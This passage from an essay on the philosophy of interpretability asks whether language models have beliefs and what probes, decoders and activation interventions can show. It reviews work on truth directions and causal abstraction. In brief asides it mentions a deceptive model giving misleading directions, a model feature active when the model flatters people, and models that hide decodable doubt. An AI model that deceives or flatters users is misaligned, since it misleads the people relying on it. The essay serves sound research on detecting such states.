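The adjusted pair has the lower penalty in both columns, so nobody needs to know where Paris is to see that it is better.

A probe that gave 0.5 to every sentence would pass the negation test. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore also require the probabilities to be coherent across logical combinations. The probability of A should equal the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". The constant probe fails this test because 0.5 + 0.5 is 1, not 0.5. Even a fully coherent candidate might track something other than truth, because the sentences true in another possible world are as consistent with each other as those true in ours.

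*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work in every domain. A probe fitted to sentences about cities should also work for sentences about plants or numbers. If a network stored truth along one direction but reversed it for certain topics, it would appear non-uniform under a simple probe. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this requirement as pragmatic, since a uniform representation of truth would let researchers decode a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know. A model that tracked truth in a more piecemeal way would still have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation. The standard also depends on the tools available, because better decoders could reveal a pattern that simple ones miss.

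*Use* requires the model to rely on the tags to produce its output, in a way appropriate to beliefs. In Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical test, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. At first it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If it now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the tag.

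It is usually hard to tell whether an internal state works as a belief, because a belief's effect on behaviour depends on what the believer wants. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from knowing which road is closed, but they would give a driver opposite directions. A representation of grammar is easier to test. If researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should follow the word with "is" instead of "are".

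Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that any current model meets all four requirements. They cite experiments on truth directions as some weak evidence against uniformity, and they accept that language models may have no belief-like representation.

### Why predicting text could favour truth

Critics such as Murray Shanahan argue that a bare language model can't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) responds that this kind of argument confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Natural selection favours organisms that reproduce, whether or not they believe truths, yet humans came to track the truth in many areas. Similarly, a model trained to continue physics textbooks might do better by representing some physics.

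Tracking truth could help with prediction even when many texts are false. In an invented example, half of all writers are careful and get 95% of capital cities right, while the other half are careless and get only 25% right. Each text names two capitals. Overall, 60% of the capitals are right, so a model that ignores the first answer should expect the second to be right with probability 0.6. But a right first answer suggests a careful writer:

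P(second right | first right) = (0.95² + 0.25²) / (0.95 + 0.25) ≈ 0.80
P(second right | first wrong) = (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.05 + 0.75) ≈ 0.29

A model that uses this information reduces its average penalty from about 0.67 to 0.54, on the scale used earlier for Canberra and Sydney. It can do this only if something inside it distinguishes right first answers from wrong ones.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed that training can lead a model to distinguish true statements from false ones. They trained a very small model on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, then, more slowly, learned to separate the two kinds of statement along a direction in activation space, which improved its predictions. They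 found a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

This makes the idea more than a bare possibility, but it doesn't show that models track exactly the truth. If careful writers all repeat the same mistake, a model will predict their texts better by grouping that mistake with the truths. In this example, pretraining rewards sorting sentences by who tends to write them, which coincides with truth only as far as careful writers are right. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that the argument can't settle whether language models have beliefs, which they say in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* is largely an empirical question.

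### From concepts to attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to look for a model's *propositional attitudes*, each of which combines a proposition with a way of holding it, such as believing or wanting. He argues that researchers who could list every concept active in a model at a given moment still wouldn't know what it was thinking. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a model that represents some group as unsuccessful might believe this, want it, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument.

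He proposes a long-term goal he calls *thought logging*, which is to list a system's attitudes as they change. In his simple example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it.

A complete log of a network's attitudes is probably impossible. Anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that either it is raining or pigs can fly, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones. Doing this would require information about the network's structure, weights and activations. It might also require facts about the network's surroundings, because many philosophers think content depends partly on the environment, and it would require at least a partial theory of which physical or computational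 conditions give a state its content. Ideally, the log would also record which attitudes were the reasons for which others.

Current methods can supply parts of a log of a network's beliefs and goals. Sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break activations down into features, can produce an open-ended list of what is active. But most items on the list look like concepts rather than propositions, and some aren't even concepts. One feature in an Anthropic model is active when the model flatters people, which a model could do without having any concept of flattery. Ordinary probes can look for whole propositions, but only ones chosen in advance, and researchers need to know which propositions are true to train the probes. Neither method clearly distinguishes beliefs from goals. Models that reason in words already produce something like a log, though it is often inaccurate and incomplete.

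Even the corridor robot's 3.2 would be hard to classify, because it can be read as either a judgement about door D or a goal. A thermostat is easier to classify because its temperature reading is separate from its target.

Chalmers uses the phrase "generalised propositional attitudes" for states that represent or aim at something, whether or not the system has a mind, and he includes the states of thermostats. Researchers can therefore log these states without first settling whether models have minds. This standard is much lower than Herrmann and Levinstein's, so a state in Chalmers's log would not necessarily be belief-like by theirs.

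### Graded states and the interpreter's sentences

Someone who agrees with Cummins could accept every test described so far and still suspect that the network contains only a graded structure, with the interpreter supplying everything that is true or false. A probe for truth measures how far an activation vector lies along some direction, which is a matter of degree. Researchers chose the sentences, labelled them, fitted the direction and converted distances into probabilities. Herrmann and Levinstein give some reason for this suspicion, since they include uniformity among their criteria partly because it is useful to interpreters.

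The Paris example shows that the worry is real. A common kind of probe has an adjustable constant, and changing it multiplies the odds of every reading by the same amount. A reading of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1. Halving both odds gives 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, or readings of about 0.67 and 0.33, which add up to 1. The candidate now passes the test it failed, although the network hasn't changed. For any single pair of readings with odds o₁ and o₂, multiplying both odds by 1/√(o₁o₂) makes the readings add up to 1.

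But the same adjustment has to work for every other pair too.

| Pair | Original readings | Sum | Readings with odds halved | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is / is not in France | 0.80, 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.67, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Lima is / is not in Peru | 0.60, 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.43, 0.25 | 0.68 |

No single adjustment fixes both rows. If one fixed probe gave coherent readings for thousands of new pairs and their combinations, the coherence couldn't come from the interpreter alone. The network's activations would have to be arranged in a way that made it possible.

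Defenders can also distinguish degrees of accuracy from degrees of confidence. Cummins's picture of a barn fits the world more or less well. A model's confidence of 0.8 that Paris is in France measures how strongly the model accepts that claim, and the claim itself is either true or false. So a graded state can have content that is not itself graded.

Like Camp, Chalmers thinks that map-like states can be true or false without being built like sentences. He suggests that their contents might be sets of possible worlds or spatial structures, but this doesn't settle who decides how inaccurate a state can be before it counts as false.

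For language models, the best reply is that the sentence is often already in the input. Suppose a model reads "Paris is in France", tags that sentence, and uses the tag to decide what to write. A researcher who reports "the model takes this sentence to be true" hasn't added the sentence. The corridor robot is different because its number doesn't come with a sentence.

The reply works less well when the model isn't reading a relevant sentence. A model planning a route might rely on a road being open even if no text has mentioned the road. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that most research has tested sentences, and suggest studying how models themselves represent possibilities. Until someone does this, the case for truth conditions is stronger for tags on sentences than for anything else that guides a model's behaviour.

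### Belief or acceptance

A state could meet all four requirements and have undisputed content, yet still not be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise the possibility that models merely *accept* things. They take this notion from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. For example, a climber who thinks a rope is probably sound might accept that it isn't and fetch another. Acceptances guide behaviour, occur in many domains and have to be fairly consistent, so Friedman and Duede doubt that existing probes could distinguish them from beliefs.

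They say beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptances change with the stakes. If the climber were a metre off the ground, she would use the first rope, though her opinion of it would be the same. To tell the two apart, researchers need to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and observe how the system's behaviour changes.

Smolin and Wilder's experiment partly tests whether a model's confidence stays the same when the stakes change, although they didn't design it for that purpose. They changed the costs and payoffs while keeping the facts of each case fixed. A single confidence value, z, for each case still predicted the capable models' decisions well, with different thresholds for different payoffs. The stakes changed what the models did without any need to suppose that their confidence changed, which is how a belief should behave. Researchers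 could run the same test on activations. If a probe's reading for "the rope is sound" fell when a prompt mentioned a longer drop, the state would look more like acceptance than belief.

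## What decoding from activations shows

A reading such as "0.8 for *the rope is sound*" comes from a probe, which researchers build and train. Some of what the reading seems to show about the network may therefore come from the probe.

### How a linear probe works

Researchers run many inputs through a finished network and save the activation vector **a** that each input produces at one layer. They label each vector according to whether its input has some property, and then fit

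p = σ(w·a + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here w·a multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant added to that sum, and σ converts the total into p, a number between 0 and 1. The probe uses p as its estimate of the probability that the input has the property. For example, if w is (2, −1), b is −0.5 and the vector is (1.2, 0.4), the total is 1.5 and p is about 0.82. Training adjusts w and b, but not the network itself, to reduce the average penalty, which is −ln p for inputs with the property and −ln(1 − p) for the rest. Geometrically, training searches for a flat boundary in activation space that separates the two kinds of input.

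A probe's perfect score on its training examples can be worthless, because a probe can sometimes fit labels that come from tossing a coin. A straight line can divide three points in a plane in any way, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. The same is true of 1,000 points in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, provided they are in general position (roughly, none of them lies in the flat space that runs through the others). If each point has a target of 1 or −1, requiring the probe's output, w·a + b, to equal the target gives 1,000 equations with 4,097 unknowns. These equations always have a solution, so a probe can perfectly fit any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the points.

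Researchers therefore test the probe on held-out examples, which were not used in training. With coin-toss labels, accuracy falls to about 50%. If accuracy stays high, the two kinds of input lie mostly on opposite sides of one boundary, at least for inputs like those in the test. Baker and colleagues call this Level 2 evidence. It shows that the layer carries the information in a format that a simple reader could use, but not that anything in the network reads it.

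### What the probe adds

Held-out accuracy can also be high because the probe has learned the task itself. Suppose the corridor robot's input has one entry per door, with a 1 for the chosen letter and 0 for the others. A probe on this input with weights of 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives the correct position for every door. But the input contains only the letter, and the information about where the doors are is in the probe's weights.

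John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to measure this effect. If a probe is supposed to decode each word's part of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. The same words recur in the held-out text, so a flexible probe can succeed by memorising each word's label. A probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels would therefore be weaker evidence about the network than one that scored 95% and 60%.

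Another control is to probe an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, drew thousands of cartoon scenes, each with four people and two animals. They tried to decode the figures' twelve coordinates from DINOv3, a network trained on unlabelled images. They measured success by R², the share of the variance the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

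The average R² was 0.88 in the trained network and 0.33 in one with the same architecture but random weights. A better-tuned probe raised the untrained figure to 0.66, so a good deal of the information was available before any training. This is because, given enough random features, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property of the input. But training clearly added something, especially for the small animals, where R² was 0.87 in the trained network and 0.17 in the untrained one (with the original probe).

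### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier, because they use similar classifiers on brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the term *decoder's dictum* for the idea that being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence about what the patterns represent. They think the dictum is widely held and false.

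Its appeal depends on the classifier being linear. The brain has to decode its own signals, and a neuron plausibly does so by adding up its inputs with different weights. A linear classifier does much the same, so it seems that the brain can read whatever the classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain does.

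How accurately a feature can be decoded from brain scans is an unreliable guide to how neurons respond to it. Most cells in the brain area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion at all. Yet Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from scans with 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+. Decoding can also fail where neurons do respond to a feature. In one part of the macaque brain, recordings from single neurons show a strong response to the identity of a face, but researchers couldn't decode identity from scans of the same area.

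Some of this is a problem with scanners, which average over many neurons. Interpretability researchers can read the exact value of every unit. They also have a better reason to use linear probes, because a unit in the next layer typically starts with a weighted sum of the activations it receives. But even if a unit could extract some property, it doesn't follow that any unit does. Suppose the corridor robot had a second hidden number that tracked the brightness of the lights, and the motor stage gave it a weight of zero. A probe would decode the brightness perfectly, although the brightness made no difference to where the robot went.

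*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* describes the mistake as treating the experimenter, rather than the rest of the cortex, as the receiver of the signal. Kriegeskorte and Douglas's (2019) definition of representation is Level 3 because it requires later regions to use the information, and decoding alone can't show that they do.

Ritchie and colleagues don't think decoding shows that a brain region represents something even when the decoded activity predicts behaviour. V1 activity can predict whether someone is experiencing a visual illusion, but this may be because V1 affects later stages of processing, and those stages represent what the person sees. A region can also carry information that merely correlates with whatever drives the behaviour. The same problems arise in neural networks, where many layers often carry versions of the same information.

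### Forming a representation and using it

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) finds the same confusion in research on networks. The hypothesis is roughly that networks represent features as directions in activation space. The survey counts 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. It criticises many of them for failing to distinguish the claim that a feature has become linearly decodable (*formation*) from the claim that later computation relies on it (*use*).

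They also doubt that the usual version of the hypothesis is testable. The claim that all features are directions is already false, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The claim that some features are directions is almost impossible to refute. They propose that researchers should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data before making any claim. A feature y is then linearly represented if some weights W and constant b satisfy

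E[ℓ(W·a + b, y)] ≤ ε,

meaning that the average error ℓ of the linear reading is no greater than a tolerance ε. To establish use as well, researchers have to change the activation and get the corresponding change in the output.

The tolerance ε, like the 0.15 metres in the corridor, comes from whoever sets the test, not from the network. The result depends just as much on which feature they test for. In Othello-GPT, probes did poorly at telling black pieces from white but reached 99% accuracy at telling "mine" from "yours". If the seven days lie evenly around a circle, a straight line in the circle's plane can separate Wednesday from the other six days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. A researcher who tested only for Wednesday would find a direction for it and might never notice the circle.

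A model can also learn a relation without representing it in the linear way researchers expect. Lee and colleagues cite work that tested linear maps on relations that models had learned well. A map from a country's activation to its capital's worked well, but a similar map from companies to their chief executives didn't. Later work found that such maps tend to appear for pairs that often occur together in the training data. So a failed linear probe isn't good evidence that a model lacks the information.

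### Running the probe backwards

Even a claim about formation can suggest too much, because a decoded property may not be one of the main axes along which a network arranges its inputs. Kutluozen and colleagues tested whether position was such an axis by also predicting the activations from the figures' positions. If the layer mainly registered where the figures were, their positions would account for most of the variance in the activations.

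| R² on the cartoon scenes | Trained DINOv3 | Untrained DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions predicted from activations | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Activations predicted from positions | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The positions were easy to decode but accounted for less than a fifth of the variance. Twelve coordinates couldn't have accounted for all of it. In one of the two drawing styles that Kutluozen and colleagues used, they could have accounted for at most about 61%, and the positions accounted for about a third of that. Positions could be decoded better from larger versions of DINOv3, but they accounted for a smaller share of the variance in those versions.

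Kutluozen and colleagues also trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on the other. The average correlation between decoded and actual positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. They consider this their strongest evidence that training gave the network directions for position that don't depend on style.

The example of the robot with the brightness number suggests that the small share of variance doesn't count against the idea that these directions have content. The robot steers using only its four door values, which have a variance of about 1.4. Suppose the brightness number has a variance of 12 and is unrelated to the doors. A probe can then decode the doors' positions with an R² of 0.99, even though those positions account for only about 10% of the variance in the two numbers together.

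The backwards test matters more for Churchland's view that a whole activation space is a map of one domain than for the question of whether a single direction has content. Kutluozen and colleagues warn that the test underrates features on low-variance directions and would also give a low score to a property that the network encodes faithfully along a curve.

### When a flexible probe finds more

Using more powerful probes to avoid the limits of linear ones can go wrong, as Steier (2026) found in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*. He wanted to know how much information networks that predict the properties of molecules carry about the arrangement of the atoms, apart from which atoms are present. He used linear regression to predict the activations from the molecules' composition, subtracted the predictions, and probed what was left.

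As a check, he tried to decode average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe got an R² of about −0.003, as expected if the information were gone. Boosted trees, which combine many yes-or-no tests on the entries, got between 0.68 and 0.95.

For example, suppose molecules contain 0, 1 or 2 oxygen atoms, and one entry in the activation vector holds the square of that number: 0, 1 or 4. The best linear prediction from the number of atoms is −1/3, 5/3 or 11/3, so subtracting it leaves 1/3, −2/3 or 1/3. A linear probe can't predict the number of atoms from these remainders, but a tree can pick out every molecule with exactly one oxygen atom by testing only whether the remainder is negative.

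Steier calls the trees' results inflated and recommends linear probes for this kind of work. That is sensible if the question is what remains linearly available. But the trees did find information about composition in the remainders, because the subtraction removed only its linear part. The linear probe's score of zero therefore doesn't show that the information was absent. Later layers of a network aren't purely linear either, so they may or may not use what the linear probe missed.

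Comparing networks that differ only in their training gives clearer evidence. Steier trained two networks with the same architecture, PaiNN, one to predict the gap between two electron energy levels and the other to predict total energy. After he subtracted the effect of composition, a linear probe for the gap scored 0.53 on the first network and 0.31 on the second. The molecules and the probing method were the same, so the difference came from what each network had learned to predict.

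### Agreement between networks

Unlike all these methods, comparing networks with each other doesn't depend on labels that researchers choose. If networks trained on different data arrange the same inputs in the same way, the arrangement can hardly come from the labels on a probe. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that networks do this increasingly as they become more capable, converging on a shared statistical model of reality even when some learn from images and others from text. Cummins drew a similar conclusion from the much smaller networks that Laakso and Cottrell compared.

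*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can make networks look more alike. Some similarity scores rise with layer width even when the activations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score.

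To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and recomputed the best match each time. From these scores they took a threshold τ that chance would rarely exceed, and rescaled the real score s (which has a maximum of 1):

s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

For instance, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if τ is 0.1, but only 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. One measure, linear CKA, compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. Its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not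 on how far apart they are. They say this refines the hypothesis rather than refuting it.

Two robots can have the same nearest neighbour for each door even when their values give very different distances between the doors. Suppose one has the usual values of 0, 1.1, 1.9 and 3.2 for doors A, B, C and D, and another has 0, 3, 5 and 50. In both, A's nearest neighbour is B, B's is C, C's is B and D's is C. But the second robot's values would be useless to a motor stage that drives the difference between two doors' values.

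The evidence against wider convergence isn't settled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, using the same preprocessing as Huh and colleagues, the trend kept its original direction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that agreement between vision and language models still grows with capability in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, though it remains well below agreement between models of the same kind.

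Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even if the strongest version of the hypothesis were correct, it wouldn't tell us what the networks represent, because of Fodor's disjunction problem. If a state in one network responds to dogs and to foxes in bad light, a matching state in another network will too, whether the content is *dog* or *dog or fox*. To choose between these, they say, researchers would need to find out which states carry the content, what the network does with them, and how they contribute to its success and failure.

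This is right, but agreement between image and text networks is still some evidence. Patterns of word use alone can't easily explain it, since one of the networks was trained without text. The things that people photograph and write about are a more likely common cause.

Landau and Keren are less convincing when they use Gröger and colleagues' result to illustrate the disjunction problem in practice. They say it shows that larger models have more chance correlations between activations and "target properties". But Gröger and colleagues measured similarity between networks, with no target property involved. The fox also isn't a chance correlation, so it would still be a problem for a theory of content after a perfect correction for chance.

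### Decoders that answer in sentences

An ordinary probe gives a number for a property the researcher has named. Newer decoders take activations and a question, and reply in words. Pan and colleagues call this task LatentQA. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, they use a language model to write prompts designed to put some attribute, such as a persona, into the activations of a separate target model. The same language model also writes questions and answers about the prompts. They then train a decoder to answer each question correctly from the activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this method to more varied training data, with the aim of answering arbitrary questions.

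These decoders are language models, so they produce words whatever activations they receive. Their output seems to provide the open-ended list of propositions that Chalmers wanted for thought logging, but its form is no evidence about the form of the state being decoded. Similarly, a person can use a street map to answer questions in sentences, even though the map isn't made of sentences.

The substance of the reply may come from the decoder too. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested decoders on simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the target model's input. They compared the decoders with a model that saw the input text but no activations.

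| Average accuracy over six kinds of fact | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes (no special training) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The activations gave no advantage on average. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This worked about as well as the LatentQA decoder for most kinds of fact, so a decoder could be recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. When they gave the decoder knowledge that the target model lacked, its answers often reflected that knowledge instead of the target's.

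To test where an answer comes from, researchers therefore need a target model and a decoder that disagree. Suppose they train the target to believe that Poland's capital is Kraków, while the decoder has learned that it is Warsaw. If the decoder answers "Kraków" when it reads this target's activations, but "Warsaw" when it reads an unaltered model's activations or the text alone, then "Kraków" must come from the altered target. But this wouldn't show whether the target held anything like the sentence "The capital of Poland is Kraków".

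Researchers could test the form by examining how errors relate to one another. Suppose a network has learned the layout of the corridor, and a decoder outputs the distances between the doors.

| What the network stores | A to B | B to C | C to D | A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four positions | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| A separate claim for each distance | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

If the network stores positions, the first three distances have to add up to the fourth, however inaccurate they are. Separate claims can be wrong independently, as Camp observed of lists of sentences. If the reported distances failed to add up, and did so in the same way across many differently worded questions, that would suggest the network stored separate claims. If they always added up, across many networks with different errors, that would suggest the networks stored something more like a map, which the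 decoder turned into sentences.

The decoder might itself make the distances consistent, because it has learned how distances work. Researchers would first have to check that it could output inconsistent distances from a network built to store them. Even then, the test would settle only the format of the network's state. Cummins and Camp would still disagree about whether a map-like state had a truth value before the decoder put it into words.

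## What changing activations shows

In his survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov observes that it's unclear what a successful probe shows. Researchers have taken success to mean that the activations are good for some purpose, that the information is readable, or only that it can be extracted. None of these interpretations covers what the network does with the information, so researchers investigate that by changing the activations and seeing what happens to the output.

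### Swapping one value for another

Suppose someone types B into the corridor robot, and an engineer records the hidden value, 1.1. When someone types C, the engineer records 1.9. On a third run someone types B again, but the engineer replaces 1.1 with 1.9 before the value reaches the motor stage. The robot drives 1.9 metres and stops within tolerance of door C, although the letter typed was B.

This is an *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, which sets part of a network to the value it would have had on a different input. The motor stage receives only values it would get in normal use, so the result is unlikely to be caused by an unusual input. If the engineer instead swaps the number that tracks the lights' brightness, the robot stops where it would have stopped anyway, so it doesn't use that number to steer.

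Swaps also reproduce errors. If the engineer types B and inserts 3.2, the robot overshoots door D by 20 centimetres, just as it does when someone types D. So the fault lies in the value or in how the motor stage responds to it.

Swapping activations can't show whether the robot's motor stage treats the value as a distance. The stage might instead contain a list that pairs 1.1 with one journey and 1.9 with another, and every swap would give the same result in either case. To tell which is true, the engineer has to try a value the network never produces, such as 2.5. A robot that treats the value as a distance will drive 2.5 metres, while one with a list has no entry for that value.

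### Information, use and misrepresentation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) makes interventions part of a general test for representation in language models. Harding starts from three conditions for activations to represent a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, that many philosophers accept in some form: the activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property. She doesn't claim that these conditions define representation, since different theories will spell them out differently.

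The test for *information* is a successful probe. If Z is the property and h is the activation vector, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone sees the vector and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected penalty can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so it gives a minimum for the information. For example, if half the nouns are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an expected penalty of 0.2 bits then shows that the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

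To test for *use*, researchers remove the information and check whether the model does worse at its task. In the robot, they could replace every hidden value with the average, 1.55. The robot would then stop between B and C on every trip and never reach a door.

This is harder in a language model because nobody knows how its later layers read the information, or therefore exactly what to remove. Harding proposes using probes as stand-ins for the later layers. An intervention removes information if it increases the uncertainty of every successful and plausible probe's output. If a probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.98, its uncertainty is about 0.14 bits, and an intervention that moves the probability to 0.5 raises the uncertainty to 1 bit. A plausible probe reads the vector roughly as the later layers might. Harding suggests it should be linear and no larger than necessary, but she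 considers both requirements open to revision.

The intervention also has to leave the other information in the vector intact. Harding gives the example of a model that fills the gap in "The man with the children [...] at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If the model relies on information about the subject's number, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. But the same vector may also carry information about the sentence's grammatical structure. If the intervention damages that too, the change in the verbs' probabilities doesn't show which information the model was using.

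*Misrepresentation* is the hardest condition to test. In another of Harding's invented examples, a model that judges grammar rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. Harding calls the interventions for such cases *modify* and *correct*. A correction would presumably change the vector so that later layers treat "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then accepted the sentence, that would support the researcher's explanation.

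But the same result is also consistent with the vector correctly representing something else, such as "verb or waltz-like noun". This is Fodor's disjunction problem again. We can test for information and use by observing the inside of the model, but to call the vector wrong we also need a standard for what it ought to represent. Harding sets this standard by stipulating the task, so her claims have the form "the model represents this property for this task". She does this partly to avoid the argument about whether language models can represent the world at all.

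*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general. It also drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representing and misrepresenting don't explain anything by themselves. That may be reasonable for someone who only wants to locate representations, but anyone asking whether a network contains anything false needs the condition.

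### Errors that a probe detects and the answer doesn't reflect

A recent experiment shows how much is missing when researchers have tested only for information. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They then made versions in which an earlier step already contained a wrong answer, such as the correct number plus one or the correct number times ten. With the clean versions, this made 1,400 worked solutions. They ran five models, all with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. (One of these was Qwen3-4B with its step-by-step reasoning switched on.)

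The researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish clean contexts from corrupted ones. They also tested whether the probe's output predicted which errors would change the model's final answer from right to wrong. Both scores below give the probability that the probe ranks a random pair of cases correctly, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Detecting the wrong step | Predicting a spoiled answer |
|---|---|---|
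| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 |

When Goel and colleagues trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on a fifth, it still scored above 0.91 for every model, so it wasn't just memorising particular kinds of mistake. Yet the four models without step-by-step reasoning each produced 258 solutions, none of which contained any expression of doubt. When asked for a confidence score, the models mostly gave one of two extreme values, and their answers were wrong about equally often with either.

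The probe's failure to predict spoiled answers doesn't show that the models ignore the information about the error, so it doesn't establish the paper title's suggestion that they know about the error but don't say so. A smoke alarm that rings in every fire can't predict which fires people will put out, even though they rely on it. Similarly, if the probe's reading is high for nearly every corrupted context, it can't separate the contexts that lead to wrong answers from the rest, whether or not the models use it.

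The models were also bad at these problems. Qwen3-4B without reasoning got 29.1% right with clean contexts and 27.9% with corrupted ones, so the corruption may have spoiled few answers for the probe to predict. With reasoning on, accuracy fell to 1.2% on corrupted problems but also to 12.8% on clean ones, so the reasoning seems to have disrupted the answers in general.

Goel and colleagues also had models redo the suspect step whenever the probe detected an error. The probe then fired on 32–39% of the corrupted problems rather than 96–100%, but accuracy didn't improve to match. They infer that what the probe detects isn't necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answers. They claim only that the information is decodable, and leave interventions on the activations to future work. One could copy the decoded component from a corrupted run into a clean run. If the model then started to recheck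 its arithmetic or express doubt, that would be evidence that it uses the information. Until a similar experiment is done, the evidence doesn't justify the word "knowing".

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers use *causal abstraction* to study how a network's states work together, which testing one state at a time doesn't show. They compare the network with a simpler algorithm that might describe it, making matching changes to both and checking whether the effects match too.

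*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the example of a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of pictures and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching pictures or neither does. One algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (P) and whether the second pair matches (Q), then answers "yes" if P and Q have the same truth value.

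To check whether a network works like this, researchers guess which part of it corresponds to Q and swap that part between two runs.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | match | no match | no |
| Source input | no match | match | no |
| Base input with Q from the source | match | match | yes |

The answer to both original inputs is "no", but the algorithm predicts "yes" after the swap. If the network's answer also changes to "yes", the swap can't merely have copied the final answer from one run to the other. The share of such swaps on which the network agrees with the algorithm is its *interchange intervention accuracy*.

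More formally, let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's, and let ω translate changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every change i that ω covers,

τ(Run(network after i)) = Run(algorithm after ω(i)).

Geiger and colleagues recount an earlier study, which found that no set of individual units in a trained network corresponded to P or Q. But when the researchers rotated the activation space so that each new coordinate mixed several units, the algorithm did describe the network.

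### Content from a causal role

Geiger and colleagues use this match to explain how a state in the middle of a network gets its content. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, for example that certain inputs stand for faces. The causes and effects of the variable Q then make it represent whether the two faces have the same expression. A part of the network that plays the same role gets the same content.

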